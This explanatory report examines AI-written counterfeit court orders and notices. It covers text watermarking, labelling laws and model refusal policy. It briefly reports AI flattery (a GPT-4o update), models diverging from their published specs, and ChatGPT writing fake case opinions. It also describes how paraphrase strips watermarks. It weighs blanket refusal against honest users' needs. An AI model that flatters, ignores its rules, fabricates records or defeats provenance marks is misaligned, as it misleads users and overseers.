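Google built a watermark called SynthID-Text into the Gemini website and app in 2024. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes this as the first real-world use of a text watermark. SynthID-Text picks each token through a small tournament among candidate tokens instead of raising the scores of certain tokens.

*MirrorMark* (2026) describes how a tournament between candidate tokens can watermark text. The program draws the candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. A two-round tournament needs four candidates, a three-round tournament needs eight, and so on. The program pairs them at random, and a function that depends on the key and the recent text gives each candidate a value. The higher value wins each match, and the next round uses a second function. The final winner becomes the next token. To check a text, the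 detector recomputes these values, which tend to be higher in watermarked writing. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) notes that the detector can do this without running the language model.

With two candidates per match, each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys, so the watermark should not harm quality. Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in a 2024 *Nature* paper by comparing user ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. The rates of thumbs up and thumbs down differed by about 0.01% and 0.02%, neither statistically significant. This is good evidence that users did not mind the watermark, but the study didn't measure how often a detector would find it in a court order.

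Detection can depend heavily on the kind of text. SynthID-Text's detector learns to recognize watermarked text from samples. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that this detector got sharply worse on text unlike its samples and needed retraining for each new model, subject or language. A ministry would therefore have to train it on circulars before using it to check them.

Whether text carries a watermark may also depend on how someone accesses the model. *Black-Box Detection* looked for SynthID-Text in the version of Gemini that Google offered to software developers in 2024 and found no trace of it, which matched what Google had said.

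### Why notices carry little signal

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy is low, one token has nearly all of the probability. After "IT IS HEREBY", for example, all four candidates in a SynthID-Text tournament will usually be "ORDERED", so the winner carries no watermark signal.

Watermarks that bias a model's word choices leave little signal where the next word is nearly fixed. Official documents have many such positions because they use stock phrases. The names, dates and case numbers usually come from the user's request, and the model can only copy them.

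Kirchenbauer and colleagues published two similar failures. An ice hockey report full of game times in a fixed format had a z-score of 2.4. A near copy of an existing news story, which the model had apparently memorised, scored −1.1, meaning it had fewer green tokens than expected by chance. A freer passage about a pop group scored 12.7.

As a rough example, suppose 160 of a notice's 200 tokens are stock phrases or copied details. Half of those 160 will be green by chance. If 80% of the other 40 are green, the total is 112, and z is only 1.7. A notice with the same mix would need about 1,100 tokens for z to reach 4.

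One remedy is to count only the tokens where the model had a real choice, as *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposed for computer code. The notice then has 32 green tokens out of 40, and z rises to 3.8, still just short of the threshold. To identify which tokens to count, the detector also needs a language model and preferably the original request.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested a similar filter on passages by Charles Dickens that a model had reworded with a watermark. The filter often had no clear benefit, and it never improved detection by more than 20%. But a model has many possible wordings when it rephrases fiction, so the filter had less to remove than it would in a notice.

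Most experiments on low-entropy text concern code, according to *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026). It adds that researchers have hardly studied translation and summaries, although people use models for both all the time. No published test seems to cover court orders or gazette notices. The results from other kinds of text mostly point the same way:

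- *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) found that detection got worse as entropy fell and improved sharply with length.
- *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) tested texts of 4 to 20 tokens. The same watermarks were easier to detect in one model's output than in another's, because the models differed in entropy.
- Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, designed two watermarks for text that is almost fully determined, such as code. They report high detection accuracy with little loss of quality.

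The last result suggests that better methods could recover some of the signal, but no method can hide a signal where only one token is acceptable.

*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* also combined the watermark with a classifier that recognises machine writing from the text itself. The combination scored in the high 90s at every level of entropy. It may do less well on notices, because a classifier relies on differences between human and machine writing, and the stock phrases are identical in both.

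Stock phrases can also cause false alarms. With a given key, the second word of a repeated pair always gets the same colour. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, if "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human text that repeats the name many times may look watermarked. They avoid this by counting each pair only once per text.

Counting each repeated phrase only once per document would deal with a circular that mentions "the competent authority" twenty times, but not with a phrase that appears once in each of a thousand circulars. If a ministry's standard closing paragraph happens to contain many green words (those the watermark favors), it will raise the score of every circular that ends with it. False alarms could then fall mostly on one office's genuine documents, even if they are very rare overall. The operator could guard against this by first testing the detector on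 the office's old, human-written templates.

### What removes the mark

This kind of watermark is in the words themselves, so the green tokens remain if someone prints the text, photographs it or retypes it word for word. Any of these would destroy a digital signature.

Changing the words removes a watermark. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, the detector did little better than guessing after another model had paraphrased the text. Google's guidance for developers warns that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce its detector's confidence, and that the watermark is weaker in factual answers, where the model has less freedom in choosing words.

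Light editing can more easily hide a watermark in a short text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green, and found that the detection score is still 6.3 after an editor changes 200 of them in the most damaging way possible. If the editor changes the same proportion of a 200-token notice, the score falls to 2.8. An honest clerk who tidies up a draft may therefore weaken the watermark by accident, though each change would do less damage than in the worst case.

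Other texts never had a watermark. Some companies may not add one, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out because they control the step that picks the next token.

Google says that SynthID-Text is not designed to stop a motivated adversary. Watermarks are more useful against accidents, such as the Hangzhou notice, where nobody was trying to hide that a chatbot had written the text. A messaging service could in principle test a fast-spreading notice for a watermark and tell readers that a machine had written it. In such cases, the test is more likely to fail because the notice is too short than because someone tried to evade detection.

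### What a mark shows about authenticity

A detected watermark is strong evidence that a machine wrote the text. A false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000 is far lower than people achieve by reading. But the evidence isn't conclusive, since researchers have shown that an outsider who studies enough of a model's output can learn to imitate its watermark.

The mark is much weaker evidence about whether an authority issued the document, since officials draft with chatbots too. The European Commission (2026) notes in its guidelines on the EU's labelling rules that marking concerns how the content was created rather than who created it.

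Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 documents are counterfeit. Suppose also that watermarked models wrote half of the counterfeits and a fifth of the genuine documents, and that the detector finds 60% of the marks. The detector will flag 30 counterfeits and 1,188 genuine documents. A flagged document then has a 2.5% chance of being counterfeit and an unflagged one has a 0.8% chance, neither of which is far from the original 1%.

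If officials come to use language models that watermark their output as often as forgers do, a watermark will not help distinguish genuine documents from counterfeits. If officials use them more often than forgers, a watermark will be slight evidence that a document is genuine.

A missing mark is even less informative. A person may have written the text, the model may not have added a mark, the text may be too short to carry a detectable one, or someone may have reworded it.

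A watermark is most useful when a document's stated date or source rules out AI-generated text. If an order is dated 2015 but its text carries a SynthID-Text watermark, somebody produced that text years later. A watermark would be nearly as strong evidence of forgery in a document attributed to a registry that does not use AI, though the registry could also simply look the document up.

### Visible labels and metadata

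Readers without a detector depend on labels they can see. The EU offers three free icons, reading "AI GENERATED", "AI MODIFIED" and "AI". According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), tests in several member states found that icons with a clear text label, such as "modified", were easier to notice and understand. Noticing and understanding a label is only the first step towards changing what people believe.

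Labels are easy to lose. When someone copies a reply from a chat window, the warning beside the window isn't copied with it, and anyone taking a screenshot can crop the warning out. A label at the top of the text is copied too, but anyone can delete it. A PDF or image can hold metadata, including a signed history in the C2PA format, but text pasted into a message can't.

The usual label, "AI-generated", also suits official documents poorly because it can be true of genuine ones, such as a circular that an official drafted with a chatbot and the minister approved. A reader who takes the label as a sign of forgery will ignore a real instruction. "Specimen, not issued by any court" is more useful because it makes clear that the document has no legal force, whether a person or a model wrote it. On a proposed order, this label can't be permanent because somebody has to remove it when the judge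 signs.

### Whether labels change belief

Experiments on AI labels have given mixed results, partly because they tested different kinds of content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

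In a study of almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated news headlines as less accurate when the headlines were labelled as AI-generated, even if they were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

These results are compatible. A reader can judge a policy argument on its merits, whoever wrote it, but has to take a headline largely on trust. An official notice is more like a headline because a reader can't tell from the text whether the parking rules have really changed. Labels would therefore probably lower belief in notices, including genuine ones.

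Labelling some items can also lead people to trust unlabelled ones more than they should. In a 2020 study of fact-checking, Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines, and participants then found the false headlines without a warning more believable. The researchers called this the implied truth effect.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU about claims that came with pictures. Labels on AI-generated pictures made the false claims shown with them less credible, as intended, but did the same to true claims. The labels also made false claims more credible when they came with unlabelled, human-made pictures.

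If this effect carries over to documents, labels could help forgers. Readers who had come to expect a label on model output would be more likely to trust a counterfeit court order if the forger had removed it, while honest users would leave theirs on. The study used pictures with short claims, so the size of any such effect for court orders is unknown. The possibility is still a reason to tell the public that a missing label doesn't show that a document is genuine.

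### Labelling law in December 2026

Three legal regimes cover large AI providers, and they treat plain text differently.

| Law | Start date | Does it cover plain text? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for the marking duty on systems already on the market | Yes |
| China's measures on labelling AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | Yes |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, after an amendment in 2025 | No |

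#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets separate duties for the companies that provide AI systems and for those that use them professionally. Providers must mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, and must offer a way to detect the mark. Professional users must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that text never counts as a deepfake under the Act. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

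A voluntary code of practice sets out the technical details. By the end of July 2026 about 190 organisations had signed it, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers that signed. The Commission and a board of member states have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply.

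Under the code, images and video generally need two kinds of mark, but free-form text needs only one because it can't carry metadata. Providers must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and may leave shorter text unmarked. Many notices of an appointment or a road closure would be below that limit, and the earlier calculation suggests that somewhat longer formulaic notices would often go undetected.

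An official who receives a suspicious order may not be able to check it for a watermark. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) reports that providers may restrict their text detectors to verified experts, because text watermarks are less reliable. These experts include law enforcement, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. PPC Land doesn't list telecom departments or banks, although its list may not be complete. Providers that signed the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, someone who doesn't know which model wrote a text may have to try each company's detector.

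The European Commission's guidelines include several exceptions to the marking rule that can apply to official-looking documents. Providers need not mark output that only reproduces existing content, so a model's exact copy of a real gazette notice can go unmarked. Grammar correction and translation are also exempt. A person could therefore write a false order, have a model translate it into good official prose, and receive unmarked text without anyone breaking the rule. The translation exemption makes sense for honest users, but translation is also one of the main ways models help forgers.

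The duty to label published text has a larger gap. The duty covers official announcements, because the guidelines count public administration and justice as matters of public interest. But it does not apply if a person has reviewed the substance of the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. In the Commission's examples, a weather service must label an AI-written storm warning that it posts on social media, unless someone has reviewed it. A civil protection agency does not have to label a warning that an official has approved.

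Most government notices go through some approval, so genuine notices drafted with AI will often have no visible label. They may still carry the hidden watermark, because the provider adds it before anyone reviews the text.

Text sent to a small, closed chat group does not count as published. The Hangzhou joke would probably have fallen outside the labelling duty, both for that reason and because the resident was not using ChatGPT professionally. A picture may be treated more strictly than the same words in plain text, because the definition of a deepfake covers realistic images of objects, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A company that publishes an AI-generated picture of a stamped court order would therefore seem to have to label it.

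These guidelines are not binding, as William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) notes, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret Article 50. The Commission approved the text on 20 July but said it would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. Its website now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers translations. The grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December, so there has been almost no time to see how well the marks work in practice.

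#### China

China's measures require two kinds of label on AI-generated content, one visible and one hidden. For text, the visible label can be a notice at the beginning, middle or end, or a prominent notice in the interface around it. If the service lets users download or copy the content as a file, the file must contain a visible label too. The hidden label goes in the file's metadata and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

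Online platforms must also check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If they find other traces of AI, they mark it as suspected. Readers can therefore see how strong the evidence is, which a single label would not show. Pasted text has no metadata to check, so labelling a notice copied into a chat would depend on the user's declaration or on other traces.

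The main exception allows a provider to supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it. The provider must first make the user responsible for labelling in the user agreement, and must keep records of the request for at least six months. Someone can therefore lawfully obtain an unlabelled text in the form of a government notice. If that person passes it off as real, the police may be able to trace it through the provider's records, which they could not do with a label that had been removed from the text.

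#### California

California's law applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. From 2027, large online platforms must show users any such information they find in a file.

The law does not apply to text, so it does not require a provider to mark a counterfeit court order that its chatbot writes as plain text. But if the same company's image generator produces a picture of that order, with a seal and a signature, the picture must carry the hidden disclosure.

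## When a model should decline, label or draft

Rules on watermarks and labels apply after a model has written something. Developers can also train a model to decline some requests or to leave parts of a document blank. The sensible choice depends on whether the user wants a fact or an imitation.

### A user who wants a fact

If a resident asks whether the city has changed its parking rules and the model replies with a plausible notice that it made up, it has misled her, even though nobody meant any harm. To be honest with her, the model should find the real notice, or say that it found none and tell her where the city publishes them. Leaving blanks in an invented notice or labeling it as a sample wouldn't help, because she still wouldn't know whether the rules had changed.

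A question is harder to answer well when it assumes that a record exists. Somebody who saw the Hangzhou screenshot might ask for a summary of the notice that ended the driving restrictions. The model should correct the premise before doing anything else. If it simply does as it is told, it will summarise a notice that the city never issued. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update to the *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, that clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises.

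A user who asks for an imitation knows that the model is making the document up, so the model deceives nobody by writing it. The remaining question is whether somebody will misuse the document by presenting it as real.

A lawyer who asks for a proposed order with supporting authorities wants new wording but real cases. In *Payne v. State*, a Georgia murder appeal, the prosecutor was entitled to submit a draft order, but the draft cited cases that don't exist. A model can word such an order freely, but it should look up each citation or leave a gap for it. If a novelist asks for the same order, the model can also invent the cases, since no court will rely on them.

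### Who asks for imitations

Most requests for text in an official genre are probably honest, though nobody seems to have published a count. Honest users ask for:

- proposed orders for a judge to sign
- notices and circulars that civil servants draft for a superior's approval, such as a road closure
- specimens for teaching, such as a defective order in which law students have to find the mistake
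- papers for moot courts, where students argue an appeal in an invented case and need an invented judgment to appeal against
- props for novels, films and games
- satire, such as a gazette notice that appoints a cat as minister of fisheries
- translations of real orders for people who can't read the court's language
- test data for software that reads or checks official documents, because real orders contain people's names and addresses

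These users need different amounts of detail. A civil servant can leave out the notice number, since the gazette's office will assign it later. A translator has to reproduce the real number. Software that extracts case numbers can't be tested on orders that have none, and a program that detects forgeries needs examples that look complete.

### Four responses to three requests

A model asked for an official document can refuse, draft it with the case number, date, signature and seal left blank, draft it with a visible label, or comply fully. The table applies each response to three requests. A clerk wants a gazette notice about a market's new opening hours. A novelist wants a search warrant for a detective story. A third user wants a "court order" to send to a web host so that it will take down a page about him, although no court has ruled on the page.

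| Response | Clerk's gazette notice | Novelist's warrant | "Court order" for a web host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The clerk adapts last year's notice and loses some time | She writes it herself, and nobody is any safer | He has to find the wording elsewhere |
| Leave blanks | Fits how the office works | She has to fill them in if the page appears in the book | He gets the wording and adds the rest in a minute |
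| Add a label | Somebody has to delete it before publication | Harmless above the text, but a nuisance inside it | He deletes it |
| Comply fully | The model has to invent a number and a date | Gives her what she needs | He gets a counterfeit that is ready to send |

A clerk who asks for a notice is best served by a draft with blanks. The model doesn't have access to the next notice number, so if it fills in every field, it will make one up, and a busy office might print it. A novelist who asks for a warrant should get a complete one, preferably from an invented judge in an invented court. Those inventions barely affect the story and make the page useless to a fraudster.

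The model should refuse to write the order for the web host. Leaving blanks or adding a label would not be enough, because the user has said he will present the document as real. But he may have a fair complaint about the page, so the model can offer to draft a removal request in his own name or a claim that he can file with a court. Either might get the page taken down lawfully.

If a lawyer asks for an order telling a web host to remove a page and plans to submit it to a judge, the model should draft it, even if the wording matches the fraudster's exactly. The two requests differ in where the document will be sent, which the model can infer only from what the user says or from the context.

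### Should a model refuse when nobody states a purpose?

Suppose a user asks a model to write a High Court order directing internet providers to block a named website. The argument for refusing all such requests is that counterfeits do serious harm, and that refusing reduces their supply with little inconvenience to honest people.

The risk of serious harm supports refusing to draft documents that make a stranger act at once, such as blocking orders and warrants, far more strongly than it supports refusing all official documents. Two forged orders were enough to block 129 websites in India, and a forged release order could free a dangerous prisoner. The objection to a broader refusal is that such cases are a tiny part of what people ask for. A fake notice about market hours does little damage, and a fake court order does none unless somebody presents it and the recipient fails to check it.

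Many people have honest reasons to ask a model for an official document, and some have no good substitute. For example, a court may tell a person without a lawyer to submit a proposed order, and that person may never have seen one. Other users can manage without a model. A clerk can copy old notices, a novelist can invent a document, and large law firms have their own templates. A general refusal would therefore most hurt the people with the least help.

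Refusal makes more sense for a real court's seal or a real judge's signature than for the text around them. Honest users lose almost nothing when a model refuses to produce these, because an office entitled to use a seal already has it, and a judge can sign her own orders.

Refusal reduces the supply of forged documents mostly by stopping people who are candid or easily discouraged. Someone angry about a web page, for example, may drop the idea of forging a court order if the first attempt fails. Other forgers can copy genuine orders or use an open-weight model. They can also start again and claim to be novelists, because a model can't verify their intent. The text is seldom the hardest part of a fraud.

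It is hard to argue both that refusal barely inconveniences honest users and that it hinders forgers, because if a clerk can easily find a template, a forger usually can too. Both can be true only where honest users have something that forgers lack, such as the office's own seal or a native command of the language. For example, a fraudster abroad who can't write official Hindi loses more from a refusal than a clerk in Lucknow does.

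A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Refusal does more good than harm if

s × r × L > (1 − s) × h

where s is the share of these requests that come from people who will present the result as real, r is the chance that refusal prevents a fraud that would otherwise have succeeded, L is the loss from that fraud, and h is the cost of a refusal to an honest user. Let L be $10,000, roughly what the plastic bag company in Ahmedabad lost. Let h be $5, or a quarter of an hour at $20 an hour. If refusal prevents one fraud in ten, it pays once more than about 1 request in 200 is dishonest. If it prevents only one in a hundred, about 1 request in 20 has to be dishonest.

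Nobody has measured s or r, so this can't settle the question, but it does explain why a stated purpose matters so much. Among people who ask for market notices, s must be tiny, but it is close to 1 among people who ask for a court order to send to a web host when no court has ruled. In that case, refusing is worthwhile even if it rarely works.

A model also has a reason to refuse an openly dishonest request even when the user could get the document elsewhere. A locksmith who knows that a customer plans a burglary shouldn't make the key, even if there is another locksmith across the road. Similarly, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the model should refuse a user who indicates illicit intent, even if it would have given the same information in another context, because helping would be "an implicit endorsement". This argument applies to the web host request but not to a user who gives no purpose.

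### What blanks can do

Leaving blanks in a draft offers less protection than it seems to, because the user can fill them in. The blanks are meant to withhold the details that make a document pass as real while still giving honest drafters what they need, but the user can supply false details. The telecom department acted on the forged Allahabad order even though its case number matched nothing in the court's records, so any number of the right length would have worked.

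Blank fields work better to keep a draft from being mistaken for a real document. A notice without a number, date or signature looks like a draft to most readers, even after somebody forwards a screenshot without the surrounding conversation. The Hangzhou text might have spread less if its start date had been left blank. Leaving fields blank also keeps the model from inventing details such as a docket number.

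Blanks in a draft may also help a court or the police later. Someone who fills in a judge's name and a case number will find it hard to argue that he passed the draft on by mistake. Under the English forgery statute, prosecutors must prove what the maker intended, and a saved conversation containing only the unfinished draft would be useful evidence.

Blanks can be worthwhile even if they rarely prevent fraud, because honest drafters can fill them in quickly. Suppose a clerk takes ten seconds to do so, at a cost of about six cents, and blanks prevent only one fraud in a hundred. With the other figures unchanged, the benefit exceeds the cost once about 1 request in 1,800 is dishonest. The case for blanks is weaker for test data, where somebody may need ten thousand complete orders, and for fiction, where a prop with empty lines looks unfinished.

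### What labels can do

A label is meant to warn the reader with almost no extra work for the writer. But a user can delete it, and readers who have come to expect labels may trust an unlabeled counterfeit more than they otherwise would.

A label suits a document that will never become official, such as a specimen for a law class. "SPECIMEN" in the title and again on the signature line is harder to crop out of a screenshot than a sentence at the end. A label also suits a translation, because readers need to know that the text is translated, and translators normally say so in a heading.

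A document's contents can also show that it is fictional. A warrant from the "Marlow County Court" is harmless if there is no Marlow County, and a novelist has no reason to change it. A user who wanted to deceive someone would have to replace the court, the judge and probably the address. Courts could make this easier by reserving a range of case numbers for specimens, much as the administrators of North America's telephone numbers reserve 555-0100 to 555-0199 for fiction. A forger could still substitute another number, but honest writers, teachers and software testers could produce complete documents that anyone could recognise as fictional by looking up the number.

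When a request names a real authority but gives no purpose, a draft with blanks seems the best default because it serves most honest users and avoids inventing facts. A complete document makes sense if the authority is fictional. It also makes sense if the user has explained a need such as teaching or testing, and the model can then add a label. The model should refuse users who reveal that they mean to deceive, as well as requests for real seals or signatures.

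### What the companies' policies cover

AI companies publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do, and documents such as the *Model Spec*, which describe how the model should respond.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" as well as illicit activities. They don't name forged court orders or other official documents, but sending a web host a false order is plainly deceit. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* covers its agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online. Users also may not have the agent impersonate organisations without consent or a legal right, which a clerk drafting for her own ministry has.

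Two other parts of OpenAI's usage policies affect honest officials. Customers may not automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include law and essential government services. An office may use a model to draft a notice that cancels somebody's benefits, but a person has to review it before it takes effect. Customers also need OpenAI's approval to use its services for law enforcement, so a police officer may need permission to get help with a genuine summons, although a novelist can get help with a fake one without it.

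Under the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, if a user's intent in a single conversation is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, the model should normally assume good intentions and comply. It should never ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, it should calculate the volume of a sphere one metre in radius for somebody who asks about a spherical bomb in passing, but not for somebody who wants to build the bomb and needs to know how much explosive to buy.

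Under this guidance, a model asked for an official document would refuse a user who wants to fool a web host but help one who doesn't mention a purpose. The ban on quizzing users is sensible because the question would annoy honest clerks without stopping liars, who will give the right answer. The model can still ask for details it needs for the draft, such as which court will receive it, and the answer may reveal the purpose.

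OpenAI acknowledges in the same version that scams and spam are hard to address through the model's behaviour because they depend on how people later use what it writes. The company deals with them mainly at the system level, for example by monitoring accounts. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that a single request for a court order would not, such as forty requests in a week that each name a different court.

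The argument that text becomes deceptive only through its use holds for a sales e-mail but is less convincing for a complete court order. An order with a real judge's name and a docket number already purports to come from that judge when the model finishes it. This is a good reason for a model to leave the name and number blank unless the user needs them, though it doesn't justify refusing every such request.

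A separate rule on translation raises a similar problem. It let the model translate, reformat or correct sensitive text that the user had supplied, even if the model would not have written that text itself. The stated reason was that the user already had the content and many simpler tools could do the same job. That reason only partly applies to a false order, because the forger has the content but may lack fluent official prose in the court's language. The rule excluded correcting instructions meant for illicit activities, so it wouldn't cover a user who admits that the order is fake.

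OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec* more than once, and published a new version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, two of which match the duties discussed here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A forged order in a web host's inbox is a foreseeable consequence if the user has said he plans to send one. If he hasn't, whether it is foreseeable depends on how large s is.

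In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the spec with an earlier one and considers them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the approach to unclear intent has probably survived. He notes that the description of the strictest rules, which no user can override, now puts more emphasis on violating applicable laws. This could matter for forgery, a crime almost everywhere, although in English law the crime depends on an intention that the model can't see. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A request for an order, made without any explanation, would be a better example than most of them.

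Anthropic's usage policy likewise prohibits fraud and scams. Its constitution, the document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have, leaves more to judgment. In the version published in January 2026, Claude is supposed to imagine all the people who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that works best across the whole group. Some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, while others are worth doing even if most senders have bad intentions. This is close to the calculation above, with the model estimating s and L itself. This approach allows finer distinctions than a fixed rule, but it is harder for users to predict, and the estimate may be wrong.

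The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited use policy forbids fraud, and it forbids impersonation and misleading claims about governmental processes when the aim is to deceive. It allows exceptions for educational and artistic purposes, which cover the law teacher and the novelist. As with OpenAI's rules, whether a request is allowed depends mostly on the user's aim, which Google can rarely observe.

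### Whether models follow these policies

No published test seems to measure how often current models comply with requests for counterfeit court orders or government notices. Individual cases show only that some have. ChatGPT wrote counterfeit opinions for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, and police in Ahmedabad say that a suspect used it to write purchase orders in a hospital's name. The model may have had no sign of fraud in either case.

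A written policy is not good evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between models' behavior and their developers' published rules. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) describes the tests OpenAI has since built to cover the whole *Model Spec*. General tests like these could show that a model follows its rules well on average but miss a weakness in one type of document.

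A useful test would send each model requests for the same document with different purposes. One user would want a court order to submit to a judge, another would want it to fool a web host, and a third would give no reason. The testers would record how often the model refused, left blanks, added a label or wrote a complete document. They would have to report both how often it refused honest requests and how often it complied with dishonest ones, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe on the second measure alone.

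The test should also cover images and several languages, since a model that declines in English may comply in Hindi. Publishing the rates would help developers and offices that receive documents, but including the prompts that worked would mainly help forgers.

### India's rules of February 2026

India has gone further than company policy by regulating the tools themselves. The IT ministry published amendments to its rules for online intermediaries in the official gazette on 10 February 2026 as notification G.S.R. 120(E), according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. They took effect ten days later. Intermediaries are companies that store, send or otherwise handle electronic records for others, such as social media platforms and web hosts.

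The rules introduce the term "synthetically generated information", which Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026) explains as meaning audio, visual or audio-visual information created or altered artificially or with an algorithm so that it appears real. DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) notes that intermediaries offering tools for making such content must label it prominently. A label is not enough for some content, which intermediaries must use technical measures to prevent. In this category, Open Magazine's *Centre Notifies Strict Guidelines to Counter AI Misinformation and Deepfakes* lists child sexual abuse material, misleading impersonations and false electronic records, the last of which the rules call a "false document or false electronic record".

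The definition exempts documents, presentations, PDF files, and training and research materials that people create routinely or in good faith. The exemption extends to "illustrative, hypothetical, draft, template-based or conceptual content", according to a summary on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles. That wording fits a proposed order, a moot court judgment and a specimen for a class. The ministry's FAQ also mentions publishing notices (India TV, 2026), so the clerk's gazette notice is exempt. The exemption does not apply if the result is a false document. ThePrint reports that the ministry contrasts exempt paperwork with fake certificates, fake official letters and forged IDs.

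Whether the tool should draft the novelist's warrant depends on what the new rules mean by "false". Under India's criminal code, a person makes a false document only by acting dishonestly or fraudulently. If the rules use that meaning, the novelist's warrant is not a false document, but the tool has to judge from a short request whether the user is dishonest. If "false" covers anything that wrongly looks official, the tool doesn't have to assess the user's honesty, but it has to refuse the novelist's request. The criminal law meaning seems better, since the exemption depends on good faith and expressly allows hypothetical content.

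#### Text alone

The definition covers only sound and pictures, which is its biggest limit. Nishith Desai Associates, an Indian law firm, concludes that "pure text or written content" falls outside it, and Freshfields reads it the same way. A chatbot that writes a complete High Court order as plain text is therefore outside the new duty. Freshfields adds that intermediaries' older duties about unlawful content still apply to text, but those duties are general and don't require a tool to prevent false documents in advance.

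The ministry's October 2025 draft covered any artificially or algorithmically created information. According to another article on Mondaq, such a broad definition would have had unintended consequences. That is probably right, since the definition would have covered almost every e-mail that a model helped to write. However, the narrower definition the ministry chose instead leaves out the form in which language models most often produce official documents.

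#### An image of an order

A picture of a court order, with a seal and a signature, is visual information, but it may not meet another part of the definition. According to Bar and Bench (2026), the content must depict a person or an event in a way that people could mistake for a real person or a real-world event. A court order is not a person, and calling it an event is a stretch. On a strict reading, the rules would not cover even a photograph of a forged order.

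That reading is hard to accept because it would make parts of the rules pointless. If no document could count as synthetically generated information, there would be no need to exempt honest documents, and the duty to prevent false ones would cover almost nothing. The ministry's examples of fake certificates and official letters also count against that reading. A court order also arguably depicts an event, a judge's decision on a certain date. A court would therefore probably hold that the definition covers an image of a forged order, although a defendant could use the definition's wording to argue otherwise.

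A PDF falls somewhere between the two. It looks like a picture of a page, but the file may contain only text and layout instructions. The exemption names PDF files, which suggests that the ministry thought the definition could otherwise cover them. A tool that writes a false order in a chat window might then have no duty to stop it until the user clicks to save it as a PDF.

The forged Rajasthan and Allahabad orders reached the telecom department five and six months after the rules took effect. Nobody knows how the forger made them. If he used a chatbot for the wording and ordinary software on his own computer for the logo, the seal and the QR code, the new duty probably would not have applied to either.
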